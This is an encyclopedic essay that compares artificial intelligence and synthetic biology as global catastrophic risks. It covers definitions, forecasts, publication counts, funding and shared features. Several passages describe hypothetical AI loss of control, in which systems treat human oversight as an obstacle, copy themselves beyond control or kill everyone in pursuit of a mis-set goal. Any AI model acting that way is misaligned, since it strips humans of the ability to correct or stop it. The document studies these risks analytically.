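# Artificial intelligence and synthetic biology compared as global catastrophic risks

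## What counts as a global catastrophe, and what the two risks include

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. Researchers who study such risks look at nuclear war, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, climate change and pandemics, as well as new technologies whose power to do harm is still growing. Two of these technologies, artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, are at or near the top of many lists of these risks. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, genomes and organisms, including changes to existing ones.

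People compare the two risks because money, staff and political attention are limited. The result depends a good deal on how bad they decide an event must be to count as a global catastrophe, and on which events they include under each risk.

### Definitions and thresholds

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (how many people a risk affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). A car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is terminal for a people but not for humanity, and an existential risk is both global and terminal. Even a horrible world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

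Global catastrophic risks include existential risks, which are the most severe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection they edited, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) conceded that the term "lacks a sharp definition" and used examples to show its limits. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify, but one that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would. They deliberately left the range in between vague.

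*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) raised the threshold to the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or, as quoted by Gizmodo, a "comparable impact". A tenth of the population is now more than 800 million people, about eighty times the 2008 figure. According to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand a catastrophe, the most common meaning of the term is still the death of at least 10% of humanity within months to years.

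Sundaram and Mani (2025) call the number arbitrary in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, and describe two alternatives. In 2022, Kemp and colleagues proposed the loss of at least 25% of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, in order to separate unprecedented disasters from ones that humanity has already lived through. In 2014, Baum and Handoh had used no death count and defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system.

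Forecasters tend to count deaths because they need outcomes that someone can later check. The largest exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes it as a contest between subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Its AI questions defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000.

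In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects simply equating existential catastrophe with human extinction, partly because humanity will eventually die out anyway. A civilisation might also survive in large numbers but permanently lose most of its potential. The table applies the main definitions to one historical and one hypothetical case.

| Definition | Where it comes from | The 1918 influenza pandemic | Permanent rule by AI systems, without mass deaths |
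|---|---|---|---|
| Serious damage to well-being worldwide, such as 10 million deaths | Bostrom and Cirkovic | Counts | Counts |
| About 10% of humanity dead, or a comparable impact | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Does not count | Counts only as a "comparable impact" |
| At least 25% of humanity dead, with critical systems disrupted | Kemp and colleagues | Does not count | Does not count |
| Fewer than 5,000 people alive | The XPT | Does not count | Does not count |
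| Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Bostrom | Does not count | Counts, if it drastically limits humanity's future |

The definition of a global catastrophe favours one risk or the other before anyone estimates either. The 1918 pandemic killed about 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population, by the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani cite. Covid-19 killed 7 million by the official count and perhaps 20 million in all. Pandemics have therefore caused global catastrophes if the threshold is 10 million deaths, but almost none if it is 10% of the world's population, with the Black Death of the fourteenth century as the usual exception. No AI system has caused a disaster on either scale, so a low threshold gives biological risk a history that AI risk lacks. A definition based on lost potential favours AI risk, because it includes AI scenarios in which few people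 die.

### What belongs to biological risk

Outbreaks of disease can begin naturally, by accident or through a deliberate act. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* matches each origin with a defence: public health measures for natural outbreaks, laboratory biosafety for accidents, and biosecurity, which includes disarmament, for deliberate outbreaks. Investigators cannot always tell how an outbreak began. A joint study by the World Health Organization and China in 2021 judged a laboratory incident an "extremely unlikely" source of the virus behind Covid-19, but the virus's origin is still disputed despite close examination. Any tally of past disasters by origin is therefore unreliable.

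An engineered pandemic involves a pathogen that people have made or altered, whether they release it by accident or on purpose. A laboratory can also lose control of an unaltered natural pathogen, and a state can turn one into a weapon. These would be human failures or crimes, but they would not require synthetic biology.

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the primary cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way it could happen. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or make infertile nearly everyone it reached. He worries more about engineered agents because biologists may become able to create agents more dangerous than any in nature, and because falling requirements for money, skill and equipment may put that ability within reach of small groups.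 Even so, he thinks extinction is more plausible if disease combines with other disasters than if it acts alone.

Synthetic biology is a field of work, not a type of disaster. Most of this work does not involve pathogens, and much of it is dual use: the same knowledge or tools can serve beneficial and harmful ends. *Advances in Synthetic Biology and Biosafety Governance* divides the field's hazards into biosafety (unintended harm), biosecurity (theft and misuse) and cyberbiosecurity (threats to the computer systems and data that biologists depend on). Not every hazard is a human pandemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a 2024 call by leading biologists to halt research towards one kind of synthetic organism with no natural counterpart, which they feared could spread invasively and infect people, animals and plants. Synthetic biology therefore covers more than engineered pandemics, and many pandemics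 have nothing to do with it.

Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2017) proposed the term "global catastrophic biological risks" (GCBRs) in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition*. The term covers events in which biological agents could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. The agents may be natural, deliberately released, or engineered in a laboratory and then accidentally released.

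This definition depends on whether the world's institutions could cope, not on a death toll, so the same pathogen can be a greater or lesser risk depending on the state of public health. Sundaram and Mani find it more precise than "crude statements" about 10% of the population, but they object to the word "sudden". Their colleagues at Cambridge have asked whether a slow, transmissible chronic disease might also qualify. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, set a higher threshold for the same term, applying it to biological events that could severely damage human civilisation and perhaps endanger its long-term survival.

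### What belongs to AI risk

On the AI side the useful divisions turn on what people intend and whether they can still step in.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The users may be soldiers, criminals or governments, and the system does more or less what they want. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The system fails or behaves in a way its operators did not foresee, but they can still switch it off or repair it. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

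Bostrom gave an early illustration of loss of control in 2002. Engineers ask a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human mind, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. This happens because its builders gave it the wrong goal and the power to pursue it, not because the machine is malicious.

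Humans could also lose influence gradually, without any such moment. People could hand over decisions in business, government and culture one at a time, often for sensible reasons, until they no longer control society's overall direction and cannot regain that control. Bostrom described a related category, "whimpers", in which a civilisation slowly and irrevocably develops away from what people value. Most of the thresholds above fit this kind of risk badly, because it might kill no one and could take far longer than the five years that the XPT allowed for a catastrophe.

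ÓhÉigeartaigh instead groups AI risks by how they could lead to disaster. AI could make warfare more destructive or help a military crisis escalate. It could advance dangerous work in other sciences, including biology, faster than people learn to understand and govern it. Or people could lose control of artificial general intelligence, by which he means an autonomous system with superhuman powers of thought and planning. He calls loss of control the most discussed of these scenarios and the one most directly linked to extinction. A system whose goals did not fully match human ones might treat human oversight as an obstacle and then, indifferent to human survival, change the environment in ways that killed everyone. He adds that many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

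These categories overlap. A military crisis that escalates through AI could involve misuse on one side and an accident on the other. Bostrom made a similar point about nuclear weapons, which states build deliberately and keep on hair-trigger alert, creating a risk of accidental war. Bostrom and Cirkovic had the same difficulty sorting the risks in their 2008 collection into natural, unintended and hostile ones. They put the chapters on AI and on plagues under unintended consequences and the chapter on biotechnology under hostile acts, but called such placements "often fairly arbitrary". The arrangement still introduces readers to AI as an accidental risk and to biotechnology as a deliberate one.

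### How the boundary changes the comparison

Two reports titled "AI versus biological risk" could reach different conclusions from the same facts if they define the risks differently. If one compares "pandemics" with "AI misuse", it includes natural disease, which has a long record of mass death, but leaves out loss of control, the AI scenario most closely tied to extinction. Biology will then probably look like the larger and better-documented danger. If the other compares "engineered pandemics" with "loss of control", it excludes the historical death toll from natural disease and includes the most extreme AI scenario. Neither event has ever happened on a global scale, so this second comparison has to rest on argument and expert judgement.

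The XPT forecasts illustrate how much the scope of biological risk alone can vary. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports separate median estimates for natural and engineered pathogens.

| Outcome and forecasters | Natural pathogen | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 1% | 0.8% |
| Catastrophe, biorisk experts | 0.85% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
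| Extinction, biorisk experts | 0.01% | 1% |

Leaving out natural pathogens removes more than half of the superforecasters' estimated risk of biological catastrophe but only about 15% of their estimated extinction risk. For the experts, it removes about a fifth of the catastrophe risk and about 1% of the extinction risk. These shares are approximate because medians do not strictly add up. Whether to include natural pathogens therefore matters much more when assessing the risk of 800 million deaths than the risk of extinction. The expert figures deserve some caution because only 14 biorisk experts completed the survey before the tournament and only 7 completed the one after it.

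Pandemics that people cause with AI's help count as both an AI risk and a synthetic biology risk, so an analyst who estimates the two risks separately and then adds them will count these pandemics twice.

### The criteria, and who applies them

Five criteria recur in these comparisons. Scale is how much harm a catastrophe would do if it happened. Probability is how likely it is to happen within a stated period. Speed covers how soon the catastrophe could begin, how fast it would unfold and how much warning people would have. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives now. The fewer it receives, the larger the proportional increase from each extra unit.

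Several kinds of organisation compare these risks. Among academic centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, now closed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge did much to establish the field, although Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly devoted to it. Forecasters quantify the risks, as 169 participants did in the XPT between June and October 2022. Governments came later. The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and its list of threats names severe pandemics but covers AI only under the general phrase "emerging technologies". Philanthropic funders compare risks because they have to divide a budget, and their choices shape what others study. The Open Philanthropy Project, as it was then called, paid for the work at Johns Hopkins that produced the GCBR definition. The circle is small. Jaime Yassif,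 for example, commented on that definition for the funder in 2017, and by 2023 she was a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and had co-written the rival definition, which sets a higher threshold.

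## Whether AI and synthetic biology are the most studied risks

AI is the most studied global catastrophic risk in publications that use the field's own vocabulary, and climate change is second. Writers in the field often describe AI and synthetic biology as the two most studied threats, but synthetic biology is more prominent in the plans of specialist research centres and funders than in the published literature.

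### Counting the publications

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents with the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text.

They then grouped the documents by the works they cite, a method called bibliographic coupling. Two papers are similar if their reference lists overlap, even if neither paper cites the other. A shared reference adds less to the similarity if many other documents also cite it, so that a few famous works do not make everything look alike. Roughly half of the documents had too little in common with the main body to be grouped. The nine authors read titles and abstracts from the resulting clusters and discarded those that used the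 words in another sense, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to one patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

- foundations (general concepts and definitions)
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism (the use of science to overcome human limitations)
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
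- emerging biotechnologies

AI is the focus of the most publications, with climate change a close second. In most years about a quarter of publications focus on AI, and it is discussed to some extent in nearly all the other clusters of publications. The literature is small, though. It grew from about 10 publications a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, so a quarter of the recent output is about 40 a year.

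Small groups of authors wrote most of the documents on foundations and on food security, but Jehn and colleagues found no such concentration in the AI cluster, so a few prolific writers do not account for AI's lead. The AI total does include work on subjects other than catastrophes, such as the ethics of digital minds, bias and malfunction in existing systems, and the benefits of AI. It also includes a few papers arguing that people overstate the existential risk from AI and should worry about biotechnology or nuclear weapons instead.

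### Where biology ranks

Biology is harder to rank because it is split between two clusters, pandemics and emerging biotechnologies. Jehn and colleagues do not combine them, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If AI accounts for a quarter of the documents and climate change for slightly less, the other eight clusters share about half, an average of six or seven per cent each. Two clusters of that size would total about 13%, well behind climate change. To overtake AI, the two biological clusters would each have to be nearly twice the average size.

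Even a high combined total would not show that researchers pay much attention to engineered pandemics. The pandemics cluster is mostly about governance, often with Covid-19 as the example. It includes a history of face masks, studies of false news, and research on how diseases pass from animals to people. Most of its documents use "existential risk" loosely, to mean that pandemics are very dangerous. Several documents in the biotechnology cluster discuss possible futures for synthetic biology without considering a catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues write that authors "seldom explicitly or distinctly" connect advances in the field with global catastrophic risk.

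Some biological work is also in other clusters, because the method sorts documents by their references rather than their subject. The Johns Hopkins paper that proposed the term "global catastrophic biological risks" is in the foundations cluster, and several articles on biological risk are in the transhumanism cluster. *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's general book on existential risk, is in the food security cluster. Cluster sizes therefore only roughly show how much researchers write about each hazard.

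Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although researchers have studied it since 1945. These researchers had established journals and communities decades before anyone used the term "global catastrophic risk", and most of them still do not use it. However, Boyd and Wilson (2020), whose work Jehn and colleagues cite, searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war.

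### What the search leaves out

A search for two phrases misses researchers who work on a danger without using either phrase, and nuclear war is the clearest case. Most virologists, climate scientists and machine-learning researchers never write "global catastrophic risk", and even specialists leave it out of their more technical papers. Jehn co-wrote a study of how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, but his own search missed it because it contains neither term.

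The omissions affect some hazards more than others, and for climate change they are enormous. When Pamlin and Armstrong compiled a bibliography of global risks in 2015, they considered the literature on some hazards, including climate change, "too voluminous to catalogue". Jehn and colleagues accept that their climate cluster mainly reflects how catastrophic-risk researchers view climate change, and much less how climate scientists view catastrophe. If every paper on a hazard were counted, AI would probably not rank above climate change.

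Counting only papers that mention catastrophic risk also leaves out much relevant biology research, since work on vaccines, disease surveillance or laboratory safety can reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic without mentioning one. Adding all machine-learning research to the AI total, however, would overstate how much AI risk has been studied, because much of that research makes AI systems more capable without examining their dangers.

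Scholarly catalogues such as OpenAlex miss much of the technical work on AI safety because researchers publish it on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Kirchner and colleagues (2022) gathered AI safety research from many sources and found that only a small fraction had appeared through traditional academic channels. AI's lead among people who consciously work on catastrophic risk is therefore probably larger than it appears in the OpenAlex figures.

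### Other bibliographies

Two further searches show how much the measured size of the field depends on the search terms. Sundaram and Mani searched for each term separately in Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial databases of academic literature, covering publications up to 2024. They call their analysis "crude" because much of the field's output consists of reports, forum posts and even privately circulated Google documents.

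Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, searched more widely. Their search phrases included "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of civilization", and they asked volunteers to read the abstracts and remove irrelevant results. A publication counted as relevant if it dealt explicitly with a risk of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or at least about 10 million deaths. By August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, and at least one person had judged 2,313 of them relevant.

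| Search | Database | What it looked for | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex | Either term, in full text where available | 3,437 |
| Sundaram and Mani | Scopus | "Existential risk" | 455 |
| Sundaram and Mani | Scopus | "Global catastrophic risk" | 131 |
| Sundaram and Mani | Web of Science | "Existential risk" | 244 |
| Sundaram and Mani | Web of Science | "Global catastrophic risk" | 76 |
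| Shackelford and colleagues | Scopus | Many related phrases, then human screening | 2,313 judged relevant |

Shackelford and colleagues found about four times as many documents in Scopus as Sundaram and Mani's two searches combined, although they had six fewer years of publications to search. Bostrom once remarked that there were fewer publications on human extinction than on dung beetles, which may have been true of the exact phrase "human extinction" but was a poor guide to the amount of relevant work.

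The volunteers often disagreed about which publications belonged in the field. Two or more people assessed 5,961 of the publications. At least one assessor judged 1,722 of these relevant, but two or more judged only 628 relevant. The volunteers also assigned publications to types of risk, with separate labels for biotechnology and biological disasters. Among publications that at least one person judged relevant, agreement averaged 56%. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and was also above average for AI, climate change, biological disasters and cosmic disasters such as asteroid impacts. Agreement for war and terrorism and for the failure of ecosystems was no different from the average.

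These percentages measure how readily people recognise a topic as part of the field, not how much anyone has written about it. They may help explain why synthetic biology comes to mind so easily as a leading risk. Shackelford and colleagues considered several explanations: some risks may define the field more than others, the easily recognised risks may be larger, or the volunteers may have been unrepresentative. They warned against marginalising the less distinctive risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has kept adding to the bibliography every month, according to CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*.

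### Research centres and grants

Biology is better represented in the programmes of organisations dedicated to studying catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani identify AI and biological and biotechnological risk as two of six areas that are especially common at these centres, along with natural hazards, nuclear weapons, climate and biodiversity, and global justice.

Sundaram and Mani's list of organisations devoted mainly to one topic leans further towards AI. It includes three for AI, two for environmental risk, two for nanotechnology and one for nuclear security, and has no heading for biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which both have major biological programmes, appear elsewhere in the list as a university institute and a think tank. A list like this cannot show how many people work on each risk. Sundaram and Mani consider a headcount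 about as difficult as a count of publications, because few institutions use the field's terms and relevant work at think tanks often goes unattributed.

Grants provide a more direct measure of priorities. The largest figures here come from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its total giving across all causes grew by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

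The available figure for biosecurity is a cumulative total. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that Coefficient Giving's biosecurity and pandemic preparedness fund has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. The site doesn't date the total, but it uses the name the funder adopted in 2025, and the funder was already paying for biosecurity research at Johns Hopkins by 2017. Over at least eight years, the average would be little more than $30 million a year, about a fifth of the AI commitment for 2024. Annual funding may have grown since 2017, so the current gap may be narrower.

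Other donors also fund AI work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists planned giving for 2026 of $100 million by Macroscopic Ventures and $20 million to $40 million by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although some of that may go to other causes. All these sums reflect what donors concerned with catastrophic risk choose to support, and exclude what governments spend on public health and biodefence and what AI companies pay their own safety staff. A later section considers whether either field is neglected overall.

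One person leads grantmaking for both AI safety and biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, which is expanding the two together. The common claim that AI and synthetic biology are the most studied risks fits this kind of funding priority better than it fits the publication counts, where climate change ranks between AI and biology.

### Why attention is a poor measure of danger

Researchers may study a risk because they have good reason to think it is large, but also because it interests them, they can get funding for it, or it is in the news.

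Covid-19 shifted research on global catastrophic risk towards pandemics. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed flat. The total fell, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers put other work aside to deal with the emergency, and they point to a similar shift in the life sciences, where papers on Covid-19 multiplied and those on other topics declined. The shift did not mean that nuclear war or an AI catastrophe had become less likely.

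The influence of the field's founders is more contested. Jehn and colleagues link the emphasis on AI to the many early scholars who took a particular interest in advanced AI and cited work on it in their foundational texts. An anonymous referee disputed this in the public review of the preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2024). The referee pointed out that Bostrom's 2002 paper had only one paragraph on AI, and that the 2008 essay collection had one chapter on it but much more on nuclear and natural risks. The referee thought the focus on AI came later, after researchers had studied the subject more, and was very unlikely to change.

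The publication record supports part of each account. AI did not dominate from the start, since work on foundations and governance was more prominent between 2000 and 2010. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI, has more citations than his 2002 paper, the 2008 collection or *The Precipice*. One founder's later interest in AI did a lot to draw others' attention to it.

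A donor who considers AI the greatest danger will pay for more research on AI, which produces more papers. Anyone who then treats the number of papers as evidence of danger is counting the donor's opinion twice. Open Philanthropy funded the study by Jehn and colleagues, who nonetheless recommend more research on subjects other than AI.

Years of research can also show that a danger is small. Astronomers have studied asteroids and comets for decades, yet these form no cluster in the catastrophic-risk literature, probably in part because the research found a major impact unlikely any time soon. Ecosystem collapse is also almost absent from that literature, but Jehn and colleagues find its neglect surprising, given how likely and severe its effects could be.

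## Why the two risks are grouped together

Synthetic biology belongs to the life sciences and AI to computing, and few people are expert in both. Writers who group them as global risks rely on six claims about what they have in common:

- people made both of them
- both bring large benefits, so a ban would be costly
- falling costs put dangerous capabilities within reach of small groups
- both can spread or copy themselves
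- neither has caused a global catastrophe that people could learn from
- both might cause human extinction, and not only the collapse of civilisation

Most of these claims appeared between 2000 and 2019, and several of the writers who made them also included nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of atoms and molecules. Nanotechnology has since almost dropped out of the discussion.

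### Human-made technologies with large benefits

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, sorted risks into four classes and put AI and synthetic biology in the same one. They studied risks whose impact could be "infinite", meaning the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. They left out dangers nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts.

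| Class | What defines it | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Economic and technological development already causes the threat | Extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse |
| Exogenic | People cannot control the basic probability, only the damage | Major asteroid impact, super-volcano |
| Emerging | The technology could reduce the current risks but could also have an infinite impact | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, unknown consequences |
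| Global policy | Governments respond to the other risks with destructive policies | Future bad global governance |

The emerging risks differ from the others on the list because the technologies behind them might also help with other problems on it. Pamlin and Armstrong think an extremely intelligent AI could easily combat most of the other risks, and they ask whether biologists could use synthetic biology to make countermeasures against its own dangers. Human origin does not distinguish the emerging risks, since people also cause climate change and would start a nuclear war. Pamlin and Armstrong class pandemics as a current risk and synthetic biology, which adds "human intentionality" to the traditional danger of disease, as an emerging one.

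Banning a technology with large benefits means losing those benefits, and commercial demand makes the ban hard to enforce. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made this argument about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He pointed out that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came largely from government laboratories, whereas companies were developing the three new technologies for sale. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work, which is hardest when both use the same tools. Joy still wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, a policy he called relinquishment.

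In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a general halt to new technology unrealistic and thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support narrower limits. For example, governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. The benefits of a technology are therefore a good argument against a blanket ban but a much weaker one against targeted restrictions.

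### Destructive power for small groups

Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from nuclear weapons in who could use them. Building a nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone might enable an individual or small group to cause mass destruction.

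The astronomer Martin Rees expressed a similar fear in *Our Final Century* (2003). According to a review in The Independent, the book covers genetically modified organisms, self-reproducing nanomachines and super-intelligent robots, and gives civilisation no better than an even chance of reaching the 22nd century. The reviewer called that figure "pretty much guesswork".

In the article *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) imagined millions of people each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. He suspected that such a situation was too unstable ever to arise, but he expected that millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks long before that point. If such attacks kept happening and nobody could prevent them, society might decay. The argument is mainly about collapse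 caused by embittered people with biological or computer weapons, and it does not require a machine to pursue goals of its own.

Bostrom turned this fear into a general hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful), but never a black one, a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would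 be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

One of his comparisons shows why biology worries him so much. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a biological agent in a year that would kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed.

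Reducing the number of people who want to cause such harm would lower the risk only a little, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology of this kind would be. Bostrom suggests treating a million, ten million, a hundred million and a billion deaths per attacker, and the death of everyone, as roughly equally likely. That range covers about four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers offsets only a doubling in destructiveness, which is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the risk would fall by roughly 8%. Bostrom's own estimate of the reduction is 5% or 10%.

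None of the examples that Bostrom uses to define his types of vulnerability is about AI. AI appears in his argument as part of a possible defence, an imagined surveillance system that monitors everyone through wearable cameras and alerts the police to suspicious activity. His paper strongly supports the claim about small groups for biology, but extending it to AI requires a separate argument.

### Self-copying

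Joy thought self-replication was the most dangerous feature the three technologies shared. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism, nanomachine or robot might copy itself and quickly get out of control. His main fear about genetic engineering was that someone would use it to start a plague, deliberately or by accident.

The claim fits pathogens well, because they reproduce in the people they infect without further help from whoever released them. It fits AI less directly. Joy pictured robots that could build improved versions of themselves, and he considered uncontrolled copying on computer networks much less serious because at worst it disabled a machine or a network. Today's AI systems, however, are software that can be copied in full over a network. Each copy still needs a sufficiently powerful computer, and most copying happens because people want more copies. An AI system that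 escaped human control and copied itself to other computers would come closer to Joy's fear, but it would depend on machines and electricity that people might be able to shut off.

### No precedent, and the possibility of extinction

A lack of past disasters makes a risk harder to judge because experts cannot check their calculations against experience. Bostrom gives the example of a 1954 American test of a new hydrogen bomb design. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, physicists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the earlier one.

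Neither an AI catastrophe nor an engineered pandemic has a global precedent, but natural pandemics offer a partial one. Researchers can study them to learn how diseases spread and how governments respond, although an engineered pathogen might behave differently. There is no comparable record for a worldwide loss of control over AI. The lack of precedent is not unique to these two risks, since no event has ever ended humanity.

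Pamlin and Armstrong also distinguish AI from the other risks by its likely severity. If a very intelligent AI had goals that gave no weight to human survival, they think extinction would be more likely than a lesser disaster. They make no such claim about synthetic biology, though they expect an engineered pathogen to be among its most damaging possible results. They concede that none of their twelve risks is likely to have an infinite impact directly. In most cases, an initial disaster would have to destabilize society or ecosystems enough to cause further collapse.

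### How nanotechnology dropped out

Nanotechnology was once at least as prominent as biology in these discussions. The abstract of Bostrom's 2002 paper gave "nanotech systems and machine intelligence" as its examples of radically transforming technologies. Bostrom (2009) named biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligence as sources of the century's most severe risks, and suggested that nanotechnology might produce weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or biological agents.

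*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median guesses about disasters before 2100 from specialists who met in Oxford in July 2008. For weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, participants gave a 25% chance of at least a million deaths, a 10% chance of at least a billion and a 5% chance of extinction. For superintelligent AI, the figures were 10%, 5% and 5%. Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a journalist's account of the same conference, named nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and AI in its headline and listed biotech pandemics among the dangers that "paled in comparison".

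The fear was specifically about atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology in which tiny machines would assemble molecules into products with atomic precision. Most of what people now call nanotechnology, such as new materials, has little to do with it. Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea, described desktop-sized "nanofactories" that could make a huge range of goods, including more nanofactories. States could use them to produce new weapons quickly and cheaply, and terrorists might do the same. In a more extreme scenario, known as "grey goo", self-replicating machines would consume the resources that living things depend on.

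Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) gave several reasons to pay the subject less attention. The first was that the technology might not be possible. A 2006 report by the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such manufacturing would work. Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence in the scientific literature that the proposed machines were possible.

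Open Philanthropy's reviewer also expected plenty of warning. The five specialists interviewed thought that someone who followed the field closely was extremely unlikely to miss a sudden advance, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Drexler said that grey goo could not happen by accident, and he and another specialist, Chris Phoenix, considered other dangers from nanofactories more likely and more urgent. The review concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk.

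Little has happened since then to reverse that judgement. A later profile, also called *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, cites researcher Ben Snodin's guess that there is a 4% to 5% chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040. It adds that automated scientific research could bring the technology much sooner. The Global Challenges Foundation, which published Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks, gave AI a full chapter in its later report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* but nanotechnology only a short note near the end. ÓhÉigeartaigh names only AI and engineered biology as his examples of dangerous emerging technologies.

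### Testing the six claims

If the six claims explain why people group AI with synthetic biology, they should fit these two risks better than they fit others.

| Claim | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Nanotechnology | Synthetic biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits make a ban costly | Partly: states can largely separate civil uses from weapons | Yes: fossil fuels supply much of the world's energy | Yes, if the technology works | Yes | Yes |
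| Small groups could cause disaster | No: the materials are scarce and expensive | No: it takes emissions from a great many people | Yes, if nanofactories become cheap | Increasingly | Perhaps by misusing existing systems, but not by training the largest ones |
| Spreads or copies itself | No: the chain reaction stops when the bomb's fuel disperses | No, although warming can release more greenhouse gases | Only if someone designs it to | Yes, for pathogens and other living organisms | Copies easily, but needs powerful computers |
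| No past catastrophe to learn from | Partly: two cities destroyed in 1945, but no war with nuclear weapons on both sides | Partly: warming is under way, and climate may have helped to end earlier civilisations | Yes | Partly: no engineered pandemic on a global scale, but many natural ones | Yes |
| Might cause extinction | Disputed | Disputed | In theory | Disputed | Disputed, mainly through loss of control |

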